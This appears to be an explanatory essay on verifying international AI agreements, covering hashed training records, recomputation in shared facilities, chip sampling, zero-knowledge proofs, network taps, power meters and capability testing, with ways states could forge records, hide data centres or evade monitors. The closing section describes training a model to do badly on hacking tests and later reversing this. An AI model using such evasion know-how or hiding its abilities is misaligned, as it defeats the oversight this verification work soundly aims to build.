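Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers commit to a record of each training run by handing over hashes of that record. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one word of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to recover the file. An inspector can therefore hold a hash of the training data without being able to read the data, and the developer can't later substitute a more innocent version.

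The check has four steps:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in between, and gives the inspector hashes of everything.
2. The inspector picks some of the segments between saved weights at random.
3. The developer brings the files for those segments to a computing facility that both sides trust. The computers confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the training from the start of each segment, and compare the outcome with the next saved weights.
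4. Only the result, "matches" or "does not match", leaves the facility.

Both sides can trust the facility if they split control of it. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers, while the inspected side controls the room. The inspectors then know that nobody has tampered with the test, and the inspected side can search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much information goes out.

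Inspectors can check a random sample of segments instead of repeating the whole run. If 2% of the segments are false, each check has a 98% chance of missing them, so 149 checks have about a 5% chance (0.98<sup>149</sup>) of missing them all. This is true whether the record has 10,000 segments or a million. If only 1% of the segments are false, the inspectors need 299 checks for the same odds. Even 2% of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is twice the computation that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a whole model.

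The computation needed for checking depends on how often the developer saves the weights. If it divides a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into 10,000 segments, 149 checks take about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A trusted facility with 1,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example would need about 43 days to do them. With a million segments, it would need about 10 hours. But Shavit notes that one set of saved weights may fill several terabytes, so a million sets could fill several million terabytes.

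Honest developers could also fail a check. Chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation, so two identical training runs gradually diverge and inspectors have to allow some tolerance. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed by accident, an audit of 149 segments would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors could repeat any failed check before accusing anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Inspectors could set a stricter tolerance if developers used such software.

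More seriously, a developer might construct a false record that passes. Shavit's check builds on a 2021 method for proving who trained a model, and later researchers found ways to fool that method. A state could also spend more on a forgery than was spent on the original training. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what they will need to forge. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

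A simpler version of recomputation already exists for businesses. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to adapt or run a model. The provider records hashes of its work, and the customer repeats parts of that work inside secure hardware. A state hiding a weapons programme would try much harder to defeat these checks than a provider cutting corners.

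### Sampling the chips

An accurate record of one training run does not rule out others. Shavit therefore proposes that the chips keep evidence. Every ten days or so, at a random moment, each chip's built-in software would save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that accounts for each hash.

Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses some of them to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month. Under Shavit's assumptions, this takes about 3,800 chips, or one in 26. Inspectors who examined about 770 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month. They would need to examine about 3,000 a year for the same chance of catching a run about a quarter of that size, but only 60 for one of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

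Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number would rise steeply if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

The plan also needs chips with the right security features and a reliable list of who owns them. Many existing chips lack those features and aren't on such a list. Some chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt a portion of them until inspectors could distinguish that work from AI training. A government could use that exemption to hide a training run.

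### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover computations, so a developer could in principle prove that it had followed the rules without bringing its files to a shared facility. But generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the calculation itself.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by training only a small add-on to an existing model. Proving each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop can check each proof in milliseconds.

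Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test text, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts that text. For a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, producing the proof would take about 131 seconds and checking it less than half a second. These figures are sums of timings for separate components, not measurements of a complete run.

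This kind of proof could support the limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed, since it can certify a model's loss on text the auditor picked. A rival could learn, without seeing the model's weights or training data, that it had not crossed an agreed limit. But the auditor must know the model's architecture, which may be one of the developer's most valuable secrets. The proof also does not show how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer has a better, undisclosed one.

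*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated proofs that cover training itself as "requires R&D" in April 2026. Repeating a sample of the work in a shared facility looks much more practical for large models in the next few years.

### Secure chips

Many AI chips already have security features that inspectors could use. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests confidentially. A chip could also sign a certificate identifying the code and data used to produce a model.

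These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip had done, but a state could probably defeat current versions. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. An inspected country would have the chips in its own buildings and could work on breaking their security for years. Baker and colleagues write that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

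### Network taps and power meters

Separate devices can monitor chips from outside, so inspectors don't need to trust the chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the data going in and out and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later choose some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the original data for checking in a protected facility. With 3,200 random checks, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that had falsified just 0.1% of its records.

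The device never requires both sides to trust the same processor. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each side receives its own copy of the signal and can check the other side's equipment. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number and then reveals it. The device combines the two so that neither side can control the outcome.

By June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated parts of the design in software but had not built the hardware. They expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building. It would not detect secret training that stayed inside, and a developer could still get some information out by hiding it in the ordinary answers that its models send to customers.

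Power meters could help detect secret work inside the building. Inspectors would use electricity consumption to estimate how much computation the chips had done, then compare the estimate with the work the developer had declared. Meters reveal little about algorithms, but they are imprecise. The cluster in the earlier example can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year. A 5% error in measuring its output could hide a run of about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six times the EU's threshold. That may be enough for a frontier model, given how little computation recent Claude models needed.

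### How ready the methods are

Two surveys, one dated November 2024 and the other July 2025, assess what governments could use now. For the later one, Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and considered projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the inspectors' task into four parts:

- confirming that developers did the work they declared
- testing whether that work followed the rules
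- finding undeclared work at known data centres
- finding undeclared data centres

They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts without the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure chips | Chips keep evidence of what they run | Governments may distrust the manufacturer | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
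| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Imprecise | Needs research and a trusted facility |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Those involved may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
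| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The layers that rely on people are ready first because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so many people could expose a secret project of that size. But a government could restrict the secret work to a small, closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Employees would also need legal protection, since a Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret training run could otherwise be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and employees, so that a government could not easily stop people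 from talking.

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress. This research has received little funding. Work on one family of monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

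In the earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart examine three specific goals:

| Goal | What could help | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately |
| Locate AI chips from a distance | Chips report their own location | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
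| Show that a data centre is not training a large model | Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Show that a data centre is not training a large model | Secure processors attached to each chip | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Show that a test used the right model | Confidential Computing | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |

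A limit on connection speeds between chips is attractive because inspectors could check it without seeing any code. For example, a data centre might link chips quickly within groups of 128 but very slowly between groups. The groups could still answer customers' questions, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The limit would probably restrict reinforcement learning less, because models spend much of that stage generating answers. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken the limit too.

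Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research, but they think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed inspectors enough access. Governments would have to expose more to inspectors to make up for the missing technology, which many have refused to do in the past.

### Hidden data centres

Inspections of declared sites cannot detect undeclared ones. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught, so strong inspections in one place do not make up for weak ones elsewhere. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching secret training at a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a cheat would use the hidden one and face a 30% chance of being caught. That is below the minimum of 60% needed for deterrence in the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers.

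Satellites can find many large data centres, but a government could build one underground, disguise it as another kind of building, or divide training among several smaller sites. Both surveys therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips, according to Shavit, and inspectors could monitor their production lines as they do nuclear fuel plants. Monitoring factories would do much less to find the millions of chips that companies have already bought, so inspectors would need to count existing stocks early, before their owners could hide them.

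### Untrusted equipment and leaks

Each side may suspect that inspection equipment contains a hidden function. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments use the same simple, published design and supervise its manufacture. The governments could then take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Philippe and colleagues gave warhead inspectors a similar right to take some detectors home for testing. Such checks are more realistic for a power meter than for an advanced AI chip, which has billions of parts too small to inspect easily.

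The trusted facility poses a similar problem. The inspectors may need the same type of chip as the developer to repeat its calculations accurately. If an American company made the chips, Chinese inspectors would have to rule out a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming the results on the inspectors' own hardware where possible.

The answers can also leak information. A set of 149 "matches" or "does not match" results contains at most 149 bits, far too few to reveal a model's weights. But if inspectors were free to ask any question, a single bit could reveal whether a laboratory uses a particular training technique. Both sides would therefore need to agree on the questions beforehand, which makes unexpected kinds of cheating harder to investigate.

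Human inspectors could follow up on suspicious results, but they might remember what they saw. An AI inspector might eventually do the same work, report only its conclusion and then have its memory erased. Both governments would first have to trust the AI, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

A neutral agency could reduce some of these suspicions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop gradually from existing cooperation between governments. It would start by testing frontier models and leave trial inspections of data centres until last. For national regulation, Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymised reports of how customers use the largest data centres. Auditors could also send electronic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply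 might show that a chip was busy with undeclared work, but it would not reveal what the work was.

Governments might trust a neutral agency more than each other, but the agency would take time to set up and would lack the spies and satellites that governments have. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A hostile government could place agents among the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq. The agency would be safer if its inspectors handled only sealed files and simple results, because an infiltrator would have less to steal.

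### What a model can do

Inspectors who correctly measure a training run may still not know how dangerous the resulting model is, because that also depends on the algorithms. Checking compliance with a rule about capabilities therefore requires testing the model itself, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage.

A secure test can show that the right model gave particular answers to particular questions, but not that the model performed as well as it could or that a more skilful user could not get better results from it. A developer that wanted a low score could train the model to do badly on hacking tasks and later reverse this with a little further training. That further training might use too few chips for any proposed monitoring system to detect.

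Testers would have a better chance of finding hidden abilities if they could study the weights, try further training and change their questions as they learned more. Each would also give a hostile tester more opportunity to learn the developer's methods. A trusted facility could reduce this risk by letting testers run approved programs on the weights without copying them. The result of a test of the model's hacking ability would still be sensitive, because the rival could learn from it whether its own networks were at risk.
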